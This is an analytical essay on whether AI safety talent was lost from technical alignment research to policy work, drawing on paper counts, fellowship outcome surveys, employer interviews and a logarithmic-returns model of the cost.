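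Researchers have since counted papers instead of people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers leading machine-learning and AI ethics conferences, where the number of accepted papers on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers. Growth picked up sharply after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers a wider set of 6,442 papers on safety and ethics, of which its classifiers labelled 2,874 as purely about safety. The full set had 20,690 authors, far more than any headcount, because most people who write a safety paper also work on other things.

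These papers show that technical safety drew many more people from the rest of machine learning than it can have lost to policy, but not that it kept the people it most needed. If Levin's more pessimistic colleagues were right about what alignment requires, a thousand papers on stopping chatbots from giving dangerous answers would not make up for losing the few people who could have solved a harder problem. Counting those few people would require first defining what counts as alignment research.

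### The dispute over alignment proper

People had complained for years that the field looked larger than it was. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AI alignment* compared about 300 alignment researchers with plausibly 100,000 researchers working on capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. The post put OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which worked on supervising systems more able than their supervisors, at about seven people. It also said that many of the 300 did theory with little connection to real models, and that most of the rest did work only vaguely related to the core problem.

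In *PSA*, on 12 June, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) made the stronger claim that almost nobody was working on alignment. They had been talking to someone who assumed that much of the safety community was trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. They listed only a few groups and people who were doing so: the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working alone. They classed most other safety work as indirect, including evaluations, policy, demonstrations of risk, and AI control, which means limiting the harm a system could do even if it were misaligned.

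The most detailed reply put the number doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred people", fewer than outsiders might think but far more than almost nobody. Its author counted people who improve the supervision of AI systems, study why models become dishonest, or examine how models work internally. Many of them hope to align systems slightly more capable than people, then use those systems to help align the next generation. The author thought it was a stretch to say this work wasn't alignment just because its methods might fail for much more powerful systems.

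Other replies disputed which work Nguyen and Barnett had counted as alignment research. Their count included the Alignment Research Center's speculative work on understanding models, but left out people who build on existing methods for the same purpose. It also included DeepMind's research on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes, although one commenter pointed out that debate doesn't work for systems of unlimited ability. The same commenter asked whether "alignment" meant methods that would work at any level of capability or only methods good enough for the first superintelligent systems, which could then help to align their successors.

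Nguyen and Barnett later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed it to people working directly on superintelligent AI. They added that they were neutral about whether the shortage was a mistake, and that neither of them worked on alignment.

McAleese's 2025 table shows how much the size of the field depends on its definition. The active groups he classed as agent foundations (the mathematical theory of intelligent agents) or theoretical safety research had 12 FTEs in total, and adding DeepMind's theorists and independent researchers might bring that to a few dozen. All technical safety work came to 604 FTEs, and the reply's estimate of a few hundred lies between the two. One person leaving for policy removes several per cent of the field on the strictest count, as it did in the late 2010s, but less than 0.2 per cent on the broadest.

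Under the strict definition, each loss is serious, but policy is a less likely cause of the shortage. Policy was only one of the many kinds of indirect work that Nguyen and Barnett listed, and most of the others were technical. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* in January 2026 that most of the field's people and money were going into one broad strategy of keeping AI systems under control while using them to speed up alignment research, which he called "getting AIs to do your homework". If most researchers chose that strategy because they expected it to work, theorists lost far more colleagues to other technical work than to governance.

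One commenter on *PSA* thought theory was in a slump because companies had built very capable AI without first understanding intelligence. Five years earlier, many researchers had assumed that a theory of intelligence would have to come first and would show how to steer it. Large language models made that assumption look wrong, and abstract work became harder to justify. This explanation doesn't involve policy careers. Others disagreed with this view of theory, and one pointed out that the Alignment Research Center planned to apply its methods to language models, so the work had always had a practical use.

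### What trainees did afterwards

Training programmes offer better evidence than headcounts, because they start with people who meant to work in the field. MATS is the largest of these, and most of its fellows do technical research. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reported 446 fellows over four years, with about 80 per cent of alumni then working directly in AI safety or security and around 10 per cent having co-founded safety start-ups. The earlier *Apply to MATS 9.0* put more than 200 alumni at a group of organisations that included Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and RAND, a research institute that advises governments. Both documents are advertisements for the programme. The percentages also don't separate research from policy, so a fellow who left interpretability to write policy papers at RAND would still count among the 80 per cent.

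MATS has also published less flattering results from a smaller survey. For its *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, staff surveyed a cohort of 36 about five months after the programme ended, and 18 replied. Eleven of the 18 worked full time on safety, six worked independently, four were in PhD programmes and three had no job, with some people in more than one category. Those with good news may have been more likely to reply.

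For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS and 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI. He estimated that about 80 per cent of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Two readers were surprised that the figure was so high. Clay covered only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and judged by eye who worked in safety. People who have left a field are probably less likely to list a fellowship in it, so the true figure may well be lower.

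Clay also recorded people who had done two fellowships, which gives a rough measure of movement between the fields. Technical programmes shared fellows mostly with one another. Thirteen people had done both MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme, and nine had done both MATS and AI Safety Camp. On the governance side, 13 had done both GovAI's fellowship and ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge. The pairing of GovAI and MATS, the two largest programmes on his list, is not among the ten pairs with the most fellows in common. The smallest of those pairs had four, so at most about four people out of 336 had done both GovAI and MATS. MATS shared four fellows with Talos, which places people in European policy jobs, and six with ERA.

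Those numbers are small, and some of the people counted may have moved from governance to technical work. But they also miss some moves into policy, because MATS has its own governance track and a researcher who goes straight from MATS to a policy job doesn't need a second fellowship. They are still the closest thing to a direct test of whether trained people left alignment research for policy, and they suggest that the typical fellow stays in the field they trained for.

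Introductory courses reach people earlier, when their plans are less settled. BlueDot Impact, which runs such courses, followed up 342 people who had taken its alignment course in 2022 and found 123 working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 when they began. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted such a career when they applied. The other 20 had shown no interest in one, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not otherwise have entered the field. The figures again combine technical and policy work, but if BlueDot was right about the 20, one course in one year may have added more people than Clay found moving from MATS to the GovAI and Talos fellowships.

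People trained in governance seem mostly to have stayed in the field. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that three former research scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Sophie Williams and John Halstead, took more permanent posts as research fellows. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a fellow, Claire, who worked with the UN and the US government, became a research scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Programmes choose which alumni to feature, so these examples at best represent their successful alumni.

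### Researchers who moved between the fields

Some prominent alignment researchers took government jobs. Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and then founded the Alignment Research Center. In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce appointed him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. Geoffrey Irving, who had led DeepMind's scalable alignment team, became research director of the UK's institute.

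Both men went on doing technical work, so they weren't simply losses to policy. But under the strict definition in the June 2026 dispute, testing a model for dangerous abilities is indirect work, and alignment research lost two of its most experienced people. In Christiano's case the loss was partial, since Nguyen and Barnett still described the Alignment Research Center as pursuing one of his research bets two years after his appointment.

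Richard Ngo's move was closer to the kind that critics fear. He was a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team before joining OpenAI's governance team, where he worked on what advanced AI might do and how people should prepare for it. He also wrote about the alignment problem during that period, so he is hard to place in either field.

The clearest loss involved a whole organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had once been the largest technical safety group. McAleese's 2025 tables list it as a ten-person agent foundations group that closed in 2024 and a five-person advocacy group that began the same year. The closed group had nearly as many theorists as the comparable groups that remained, which had 12 in total. The institute explained in January 2024 that it had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it wanted governments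 to stop the development of the most dangerous systems.

The institute's leaders had done alignment research for longer than almost anyone, and they changed course because they concluded that it wasn't working, without any career adviser or funder having to persuade them. Levin gave a milder form of the same reason when he reversed his advice in 2023. If researchers mostly leave for this reason, telling young people to stay in alignment would have helped only if those who left were wrong about its prospects. Some of the theorists may also have continued their research elsewhere after their team closed, rather than becoming campaigners.

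People have also moved from policy to alignment. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, worked on OpenAI's policy team, where she contributed to research on AI safety via debate. She then joined Anthropic and became known for shaping the character of its Claude models, which is a kind of alignment work. Like Ngo, she was already doing some of both kinds of work before she changed jobs. At AI companies in the late 2010s, people's work often didn't match the team they were on.

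A few well-known cases can't show how often people chose policy over alignment research, because famous researchers' moves are announced and a doctoral student's choice of a think tank over a lab is not. 80,000 Hours had better access to such students than almost anyone, but it gave no number when it reported in 2024 that many technical people were choosing governance. Its statement is hard to reconcile with Clay's data unless the people it described mostly took jobs without doing a governance fellowship first, or came from outside alignment research.

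### The competing pull of AI companies

Critics of the field's career advice have worried at least as much about people joining the teams at AI companies that make systems more capable as about people going into policy. Oliver Habryka gave this as part of his reasoning for closing the Lightcone offices, a workspace for people in the field. He thought that ideas and people from the alignment and effective altruism communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Another critic complained privately to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed roles at OpenAI and Anthropic unrelated to safety, such as IT support and general software engineering. Nine months later the critic made the complaint public because 80,000 Hours had removed one of the listings and changed little else.

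Clay's data support the worry to some extent. In reply to a reader, he estimated that around 30 fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at the companies building the most advanced AI, outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. If he counted all 30 as having left the field, they make up a little under a quarter of those who left. They also outnumber the people he found who had done both MATS and a governance fellowship. That comparison is rough, since the first figure counts current jobs and the second counts past fellowships, and nobody knows how many of the 30 were strong alignment researchers.

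The companies need the same machine-learning skills as alignment teams, but they pay more than non-profits or governments and employ far more people. One reader of McAleese's post suggested that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. At 35 per cent, that number would double in a little over two years, while technical safety, growing at 21 per cent, would take more than three and a half. Most of the new capabilities researchers would never have considered alignment, but employers in the faster-growing field can outbid alignment teams for those who would.

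Someone who leaves alignment for capabilities may also do more damage than someone who leaves for policy. The policy worker usually keeps trying to reduce the same risks, while the capabilities researcher may shorten the time that the remaining alignment researchers have. By Linch's 2022 figures, an average person shortens that time very little. The few people whose ideas speed up a whole company would shorten it much more.

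Defenders of company jobs reply that safety-minded staff can do good even in weak positions. They can learn what the companies are building, raise concerns with colleagues over lunch, and expose reckless behaviour that outsiders would never see. The critic of the job board found only the last of these arguments strong, and doubted that many employees would do this. Alignment researchers also have a reason to join a company's safety team and stay on it. One commenter on *PSA* observed that companies now share less, and that outsiders have less influence on them and often can't train or even inspect the largest models.

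## Whether alignment research could have taken in more people

Someone who chose policy left a gap in alignment research only if an alignment team would have had a place for them. MATS has twice interviewed employers about whom they need. Both times, employers had plenty of work for more researchers but too few people to manage or supervise them, so how much alignment research lost when someone left depends heavily on who that person was.

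### Whom employers wanted in 2024

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd, 2024) reports on 31 interviews, of half an hour to two hours each, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. MATS wanted to check the common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders. Interviewees spoke anonymously, and MATS summarised their answers without counting them, so readers can't tell how many employers held each view.

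MATS sorted technical staff into three types. Connectors originate research directions by linking theory with experiments, and MATS gave Christiano as an example. Iterators run experiments fast and use each result to choose the next, usually within a direction someone else set. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part in it but are most useful as managers and communicators.

| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next |
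|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies wanted experienced people to run a backlog of experiments. Most small groups had formed around one connector's idea and needed help carrying it out. As a group approached 20 staff, its founders could no longer manage everyone and looked for amplifiers. Universities also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more than the companies did.

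Hardly anyone wanted to hire an inexperienced connector. One interviewee said a lot of "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas, and MATS thought the field might be attracting too many of them. But a reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A gifted connector might start a new group, and MATS deliberately excluded the needs of new groups from its study.

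One of the study's contributors said in the comments that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The contributor thought each research direction could probably use more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers and, less importantly, enough money. When a reader suggested that 100 people working on interpretability would already have done most of the easy and valuable work, the contributor replied that the backlog of experiments was far too large for that.

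This is the best evidence that alignment research lost something when capable experimenters went elsewhere. But an employer who would like 50 more people may not have created 50 jobs, and managers had to be in place first.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking for AI companies. The team considered managers the most important people it was trying to hire and expected a shortage to limit its growth. It had struggled to find them because it wanted people who had worked in research or engineering, liked managing and believed in the team's research. The team member also thought MATS had undervalued research engineers, without whom one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible.

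The MATS contributor argued that a team needs fewer managers than iterators even when each manager matters more, because one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more iterators. The contributor credited a manager with about half the team's output, or the work of 2.5 to 5 employees, provided the team couldn't have hired those people without the manager. Many organisations also promote managers from within, so they advertise for fewer than they need.

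### Too few supervisors

Teichman's later interviews for MATS described the limit more clearly. Many talented juniors were trying to enter technical safety, but employers had too few senior people to train them. Even with money available, each senior researcher could guide only so many juniors before the quality of supervision fell. Employers therefore turned away promising juniors and looked for people who could work independently from the start.

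A bad hire took up scarce supervision time, so employers relied above all on having worked with a candidate or on a strong reference from a researcher they trusted. They gave less weight to publications and interviews. Some employers thought that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether a researcher could do well without close supervision.

Supervision wasn't the limit everywhere. Some large organisations had room for more people, but internal rules on staff numbers kept them from hiring. The AI companies mostly used their own staff, who already knew the code, for the engineering jobs that turn safety research into working products. Another outside applicant would have made little difference in either case.

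Employers expected AI tools to reduce their need for juniors in technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers got far more out of coding tools because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted code that colleagues then had to rewrite. Most of the technical organisations also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI ran more of the experiments. That would reverse the 2024 order, and interviewees in 2024 had disagreed about future needs, so neither forecast is secure.

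People disagree about how much AI progress should already affect recruitment. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one person who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 said they would already have put less effort into attracting beginners. Another replied that able newcomers use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge, so they can contribute without five years of research experience. If the first commenter is right, alignment loses very little when a beginner chooses policy in 2026, but loses more than before when an experienced researcher does.

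### How many applicants the field turned away

In the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd reported that MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage of the application. He also estimated that applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50 per cent a year, those from would-be fellows faster still, and the number of working researchers by 25 per cent. At those rates, mentor applications would more than triple in three years, while the number of working researchers would not quite double.

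Topaz, agucova and Bates, in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), expected more than 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. By McAleese's count, the whole field had been adding about 230 full-time equivalents a year, or roughly one new post for every ten fellows. The true number of fellows per post is probably lower, because some people do more than one fellowship, some are still students, and hiring may have sped up. Topaz and colleagues put the number of working researchers at a few thousand, several times McAleese's count, so they probably defined the field more loosely.

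Most alumni of MATS, the most selective programme, still work in the field, but the share fell from 80 to 75 per cent when MATS included its 2025 graduates. Recent graduates may be having more trouble finding jobs, or more of them may still be studying.

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that MATS was turning away good researchers, because the rate also falls when more unsuitable people apply. One critic of Kidd's post thought the typical MATS fellow had become worse over several cohorts, and claimed that by the end of the programme half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed. He said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved, and that the critic was probably noticing that MATS now had more mentors who ran experiments and fewer who did theory.

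In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes thought that the quality of participants had probably slipped a little. Fewer people stood out in the eighth, they said, though the fourth also had more very weak participants. Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts had drawn on people who had been worrying about AI for years, most of whom had now been through the programme.

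If that is right, the rejected applicants are much better replacements for some of the people who chose policy than for others. They probably include plenty of capable programmers, but they include far fewer people who have thought hard about alignment for several years. MATS believed connectors needed to have thought and argued about the problem for a long time.

### What one lost applicant costs

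A crowded field still loses something when a good applicant goes elsewhere, because the person hired instead may be slightly worse. MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025) presents a model that can estimate this loss, although he designed it for a different question. He thought advisers such as 80,000 Hours were encouraging people to move into AI safety without knowing how many succeeded or how much the best applicants differed from the rest.

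His example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives a tenth of her income to charity and is considering taking six months without pay to look for an AI safety job. If she fails, she loses her salary and the charities lose her donations. If she succeeds, the benefit to the world is only the difference between her work and the work of the person who would otherwise have got the job.

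Suppose *N* people apply for *K* jobs, employers can tell exactly who is best, and ability follows an exponential distribution with average *m*, so the best people are better than average but not incomparably so. One more applicant then has about a *K*/*N* chance of being hired and raises the expected total ability of the people hired by about *mK*/*N*. Dividing this gain by the chance of being hired gives *m*, so a successful applicant adds, on average, only as much as an average applicant could have produced, however many people apply.

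If employers hire *K* of *N* applicants, and the average applicant has quality *m*, the average hire has an expected quality of about *m*(1 + ln(*N*/*K*)). That would be just over 4*m* if employers were as selective as MATS, which took 4.3 per cent of applicants. An alignment team that lost such a person to policy would lose about a quarter of that person's work, since the replacement would do the other three-quarters. Most applicants wouldn't have been hired anyway, so losing a randomly chosen one would reduce the team's expected output by only about 4 per cent of *m*.

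The result is quite different if a few people are enormously better than everyone else. A successful applicant in a large field may well then be one of those few, and the next-best person would be a poor substitute. MacKinlay noted that nobody has measured whether ability in AI safety is distributed this way. Levin's 2022 advice depended on the same unsettled question.

Under one set of assumptions about rare talent, MacKinlay calculated that the field would do best with about 11,600 applicants, but that people would keep applying until there were about 178,000. Each person would give up little by applying again and wouldn't bear the losses from forgone donations and wasted effort. The numbers depend on his assumptions, but they illustrate how advice could send too many people towards alignment while still missing the few with the talent it needed. He thought the problem was less serious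 for people early in their careers, who give up less by trying.

The model holds the number of jobs fixed regardless of who applies. MATS's interviews suggest otherwise, because someone who becomes a good manager creates jobs for other people. Treating that person as filling a job another worker would have taken leaves out the jobs they create.

### Managers, founders and generalists

Topaz and colleagues, who had spoken to about 30 senior leaders in AI safety, went further than MATS and argued that the field was shortest of non-research staff, such as programme managers and recruiters. An advertisement for a research job often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a programme manager or recruiter might draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who met the core requirements. They counted about seven fellowships for these roles, with some 300 fellows a year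 in total. They also thought extra researchers were adding less than before, especially those outside the top tenth.

The three were announcing a fellowship for generalists, so they had a reason to emphasise the gap. They claimed only that generalists were harder to find, not that they mattered more than researchers. The requirements included a commitment to AI safety and a good knowledge of the field, which ruled out many competent managers.

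Kidd argued in his 2025 post that founders were undervalued too. Researchers got more status and often better pay, so people who might have started organisations either became researchers or left. He wanted the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which would require growth of about 33 to 78 per cent a year, compared with the 25 per cent he estimated. He acknowledged a conflict of interest because he co-headed a training programme.

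Readers disagreed about whether new organisations were needed. The critic of MATS's fellows thought that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and FAR could already take in "tons of talent", though he doubted that this would do the world much good. Another commenter struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one very experienced co-founder, and thought it unwise to urge junior people to start one. Somebody asked whether Apollo Research had such a co-founder at the start. If founders usually need experience, the shortage of founders is partly due to a shortage of senior people.

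*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, makes the related argument that some people at research groups such as METR and Redwood, and on Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding or joining organisations that bring in and train others. This would take experienced people away from research in the short run in the hope of having more later. Advisers and funders thought that other careers, as well as policy, might be a better use of an alignment researcher's time.

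Policy work may have drawn away managers more than experimenters. Teichman observed that many governance jobs broadly fit the amplifier type. In 2019, a physics graduate who was good with people could have gone into policy work in Washington or managed an alignment group. Kidd told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff mainly needed to hire amplifiers, and that the field had no good way of training them.

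But alignment groups can look for managers outside the small circle of people worried about AI. MATS found in 2024 that amplifiers were in good supply in the wider job market, and that organisations often successfully hired people with little background in AI safety. Several participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a senior professional could learn enough about the field for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement took years or decades to develop. Losing an amplifier to policy therefore hurts alignment research less than losing a research supervisor, provided employers will recruit outsiders.

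### The missing seniors

Alignment research probably didn't need the people who recently went into policy, apart from a few exceptional ones, since employers already reject many junior applicants. This argument is less convincing for people who chose policy between 2017 and 2020. Anyone who entered alignment research in 2018 and stayed would now have eight years' experience, and might be one of the supervisors whom employers can't find. Employers may be rejecting so many juniors in 2026 partly because too few people entered the field then.

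The strongest surviving form of the drain argument is that losing even a few future supervisors to policy would have mattered. Each would have trained others, some of whom would be supervising by now, so the effect of an early loss would have grown over time. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* describes the early practitioners as the base that made it possible to bring in so many people after 2022. With fewer of them, the field would have expanded more slowly.

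People who entered the field earlier would still have needed positions. The field had only a few dozen researchers in the late 2010s, so it had even fewer supervisors than now. Kidd recalled that in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety and very few got jobs. Kidd said it was "two years too soon or something". Most extra recruits in 2018 would probably also have failed to find jobs.

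But some of the people who did well early on needed little supervision. Kidd went from a physics doctorate into the first MATS group, which had five participants, then helped to run the next one and became co-director soon afterwards. Someone with that much initiative could have found a way into alignment research in 2018 without waiting for a job opening. Losing such people to policy would also have hurt alignment research the most, so the lack of formal jobs is a weaker objection in their case than in the average applicant's.

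Some of the people who went into policy wouldn't have stayed in alignment research. One commenter on Kidd's founders post helped MIRI recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020. The clearest success at the time was a participant who had seemed uninterested and then decided to work on AI safety. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to make OpenAI's models more capable, and was still doing that when the commenter wrote. This is only one case, but the commenter gave it as a warning that recruits may not do what the recruiter hoped. Counting everyone who went into policy as a missing alignment supervisor would therefore overstate the loss.

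People who entered later have also been catching up. Kidd said that the best alumni of MATS, which is only about four years old, were now mentors themselves or running teams at AI companies. MATS rejected about 80 per cent of the 275 people who applied to be mentors for summer 2026, though Kidd thought that at least 100 of those rejected were good enough to recommend to other programmes. He still called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety.

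His two statements are compatible if guiding a fellow for three months is much easier than supervising an employee for years. The field may then have enough people who can mentor fellows but too few who can supervise employees. Even so, the supply of experienced people is clearly growing, and a missing supervisor slowed the field's growth more in 2022 than in 2026. Part of the loss was therefore temporary, but a delay of several years in research may still be serious if powerful AI arrives soon.

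A person who chose policy in 2018 also gained experience, which policy organisations need too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds senior operators scarce across the field. If Flynn was right about the early bottleneck in policy research, the first people to work on it also made room for others. An early recruit could have had the same effect in either field, so choosing policy over alignment did harm only if alignment needed that person's experience more.

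Garfinkel, who has mathematical training, is the clearest case among the early policy researchers. Kidd now lists him among the field's successful founders. If he had gone into alignment research instead, that field might have had another senior person able to bring in others, but governance would have gone without him.

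## A worked estimate of the cost

Judging whether a choice like Garfinkel's did more harm than good means comparing the value of an extra person in alignment with that of an extra person in policy. A short calculation can do this for a group of people and combine the four conditions for a harmful drain. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing which guesses the answer depends on.

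### What one more person adds

Suppose the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it. Each doubling then adds the same amount, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 300 to 600. If *A* people work on alignment and *P* on policy, the combined value is *a* ln *A* + *p* ln *P*, where *a* and *p* are weights for how much each field matters. Differentiating gives the value of one more person, *a*/*A* in alignment and *p*/*P* in policy. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same formula to compare causes.

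An average newcomer therefore adds more in alignment than in policy only if *a*/*p* is greater than *A*/*P*. The ratio *a*/*p* is how many times more an extra person would add in alignment if the two fields were the same size. With 300 people in alignment and 100 in policy in 2022, that ratio had to be greater than 3. With 600 and 500 in 2025, it had to be greater than 1.2. Levin's illustrative ratio of ten exceeds both thresholds. McAleese's later tables show a much larger policy field in 2022, which lowers that year's threshold to 1.3.

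The formula measures what the next person adds, which is less than the average person's contribution. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an earlier model of a single career, assumed a 10 per cent chance that alignment researchers would avert disaster in the scenarios where their work mattered, and divided that chance by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gave the average, and a revised version used a curve that falls as the field grows. Under the logarithmic rule, if a one-person field is worth nothing, the average researcher in a field of 300 contributes 5.7 times as much as the next one to join.

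### Why a logarithm

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for the rule in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute. He had in mind fields made up of many separate problems, such as research or lobbying for a range of related policy changes. People tend to solve the easy problems first. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, and each takes 5 per cent more work than the one before. Once the field is well under way, every doubling of the total work solves about 14 more problems.

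The evidence for the rule is mostly from science. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while spending has grown exponentially, which fits the rule, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledged there may be other causes. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. But the rule probably fails at the very beginning and end of a field. Roland Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. Neither alignment nor AI policy was mature in 2022.

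The logarithm belongs to a family of curves, which *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives from the way good opportunities become scarcer. In this family, one more person adds the field's weight divided by a power of its headcount. A power of 1 gives the logarithm and a power of 0.5 gives the square root. Open Philanthropy has treated returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but used a power of 0.375 for the charities that GiveWell recommends. A power of 0.5 lowers the thresholds for 2022 and 2025 from 3 and 1.2 to 1.7 and 1.1, and a power of 0.375 lowers them to 1.5 and 1.07. Policy's small size was therefore a weaker reason to choose it if returns diminish slowly.

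In a comment on that post, Cotton-Barratt said he still leaned towards his own version for research breakthroughs. He thought the other curves might suit research funding, because a funder can always find plenty of mediocre projects to pay for.

### Twenty people who chose policy

Suppose that in 2022 advice, grants or prestige led 20 people into policy work. This assumes that the first condition, influence, holds. The next two conditions require guesses about how many of the 20 would otherwise have tried alignment, how many of those were suited to it, and how many of the suited people would have filled a place that would otherwise have stayed empty.

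| | Low guesses | High guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Would otherwise have tried alignment | 30% | 60% |
| Suited to it, of those who tried | 30% | 60% |
| Found a place, of those suited | 50% | 90% |
| Researchers lost, out of 20 people | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Loss to a field of 300 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Policy had 100 people, so it gained 20 per cent if all 20 were effective there. On the low guesses, the move was a mistake only if alignment mattered more than about 67 times as much as policy (20 divided by 0.3). On the high guesses, the figure is about 9. If only half the 20 were effective in policy, the figures fall to about 33 and 5. These estimates use percentages to approximate logarithms, which is slightly inaccurate for a gain as large as 20 per cent. Exact logarithms give 61 and 8.5 instead of 67 and 9.

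The number of people who moved hardly affects the answer, because it raises the loss and the gain together. The break-even ratio is (*A*/*P*) × (*e*/*r*), where *e* is the share who were effective in policy and *r* is the share who would have become useful extra researchers. *r* is 4.5 per cent on the low guesses and 32 per cent on the high ones, which changes the ratio sevenfold, far more than any reasonable correction to the headcounts would.

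| How many of the 20 were effective in policy | Break-even ratio, low guesses | Break-even ratio, high guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, all | 67 | 9 |
| 2022, half | 33 | 5 |
| 2022, a tenth | 7 | 0.9 |
| 2025, all | 27 | 4 |
| 2025, half | 13 | 1.9 |

The rows for a tenth allow for Flynn's view that most newcomers to policy research couldn't yet contribute. He wrote in 2017, and policy had more jobs by 2022. But on the high guesses, a failure rate of that size would have made moving to policy a mistake even if the two fields mattered equally.

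The rows in which all 20 succeed in policy are probably too generous to policy, because a would-be researcher succeeds only if they are suited to the work and find a place, while everyone who goes into policy does well. If the 20 had the same chance of success in policy as in alignment, the guesses about suitability and finding a place would cancel out. The break-even ratio would then be 3 divided by the share who would otherwise have tried alignment, which is 10 on the low guesses and 5 on the high ones. Someone who believed Levin's ratio of ten would be undecided on the low guesses and regret the move on the high ones.

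### If headcounts mislead

The calculation assumes that an extra person will do more good in a smaller field. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* objects that a field may be small for good reason. If all funders had the same values and information, they would move money to wherever it did most good, until an extra dollar did equal good in every field they funded. A newcomer could then learn nothing about where to go from the sizes of the fields.

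Alignment and policy were closer to this situation than most pairs of causes because the same funder and career adviser supported both. The three-to-one split in 2022 may partly reflect their judgement that alignment mattered about three times as much. If so, an average newcomer would have added the same to either field. Even then, moving the 20 people would have been worthwhile in every 2022 row of the table, except where only a tenth succeeded in policy and the high guesses held. But many governments and universities employed policy specialists for their own reasons, so the split can't be read as one considered judgement.

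A very small field may also be less productive than the formula implies. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, wrote that he once saw it as an advantage that seemingly nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. He later saw it as a disadvantage too, because starting on a new cause requires set-up work. For the handful of people in long-term AI policy in the late 2010s, the formula greatly overstates what a newcomer added, and so it understates the harm from any drain in those years. It also leaves out how the pioneers made their successors' work easier. By 2022, with 100 people or more in policy, both errors were probably smaller.

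In politics, returns may increase before they diminish. A bill needs a majority, so campaigners who persuade two-fifths of a legislature may achieve nothing, and votes beyond the majority add nothing. Twenty more advocates could therefore be worth far more or far less than a 20 per cent gain, depending on how close the vote is.

Alignment may be similar. *Against neglectedness* uses the term "clustered value problems" for problems where work yields almost nothing until the last piece is finished, and suggests that safe AI could be one if any flaw might still lead to disaster. In that case all the work has to be done, including the hard parts, and each person's share is worth the same whether they join first or last. If both fields were like this, their sizes would no longer affect the calculation, and the 2022 break-even ratios would fall from 67 and 9 to 22 and 3. Most of the case for the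 move would remain, because it rests on the guess that few of the 20 would have become researchers.

Those lower figures are also how many effective policy workers one lost researcher would have to be worth. In 2018 the median leader in 80,000 Hours' survey valued a technical safety researcher at only 1.75 times an AI strategy researcher. That is well below 22 and 3, but just above the 1.5 that applies if the high guesses hold and half the 20 fail in policy.

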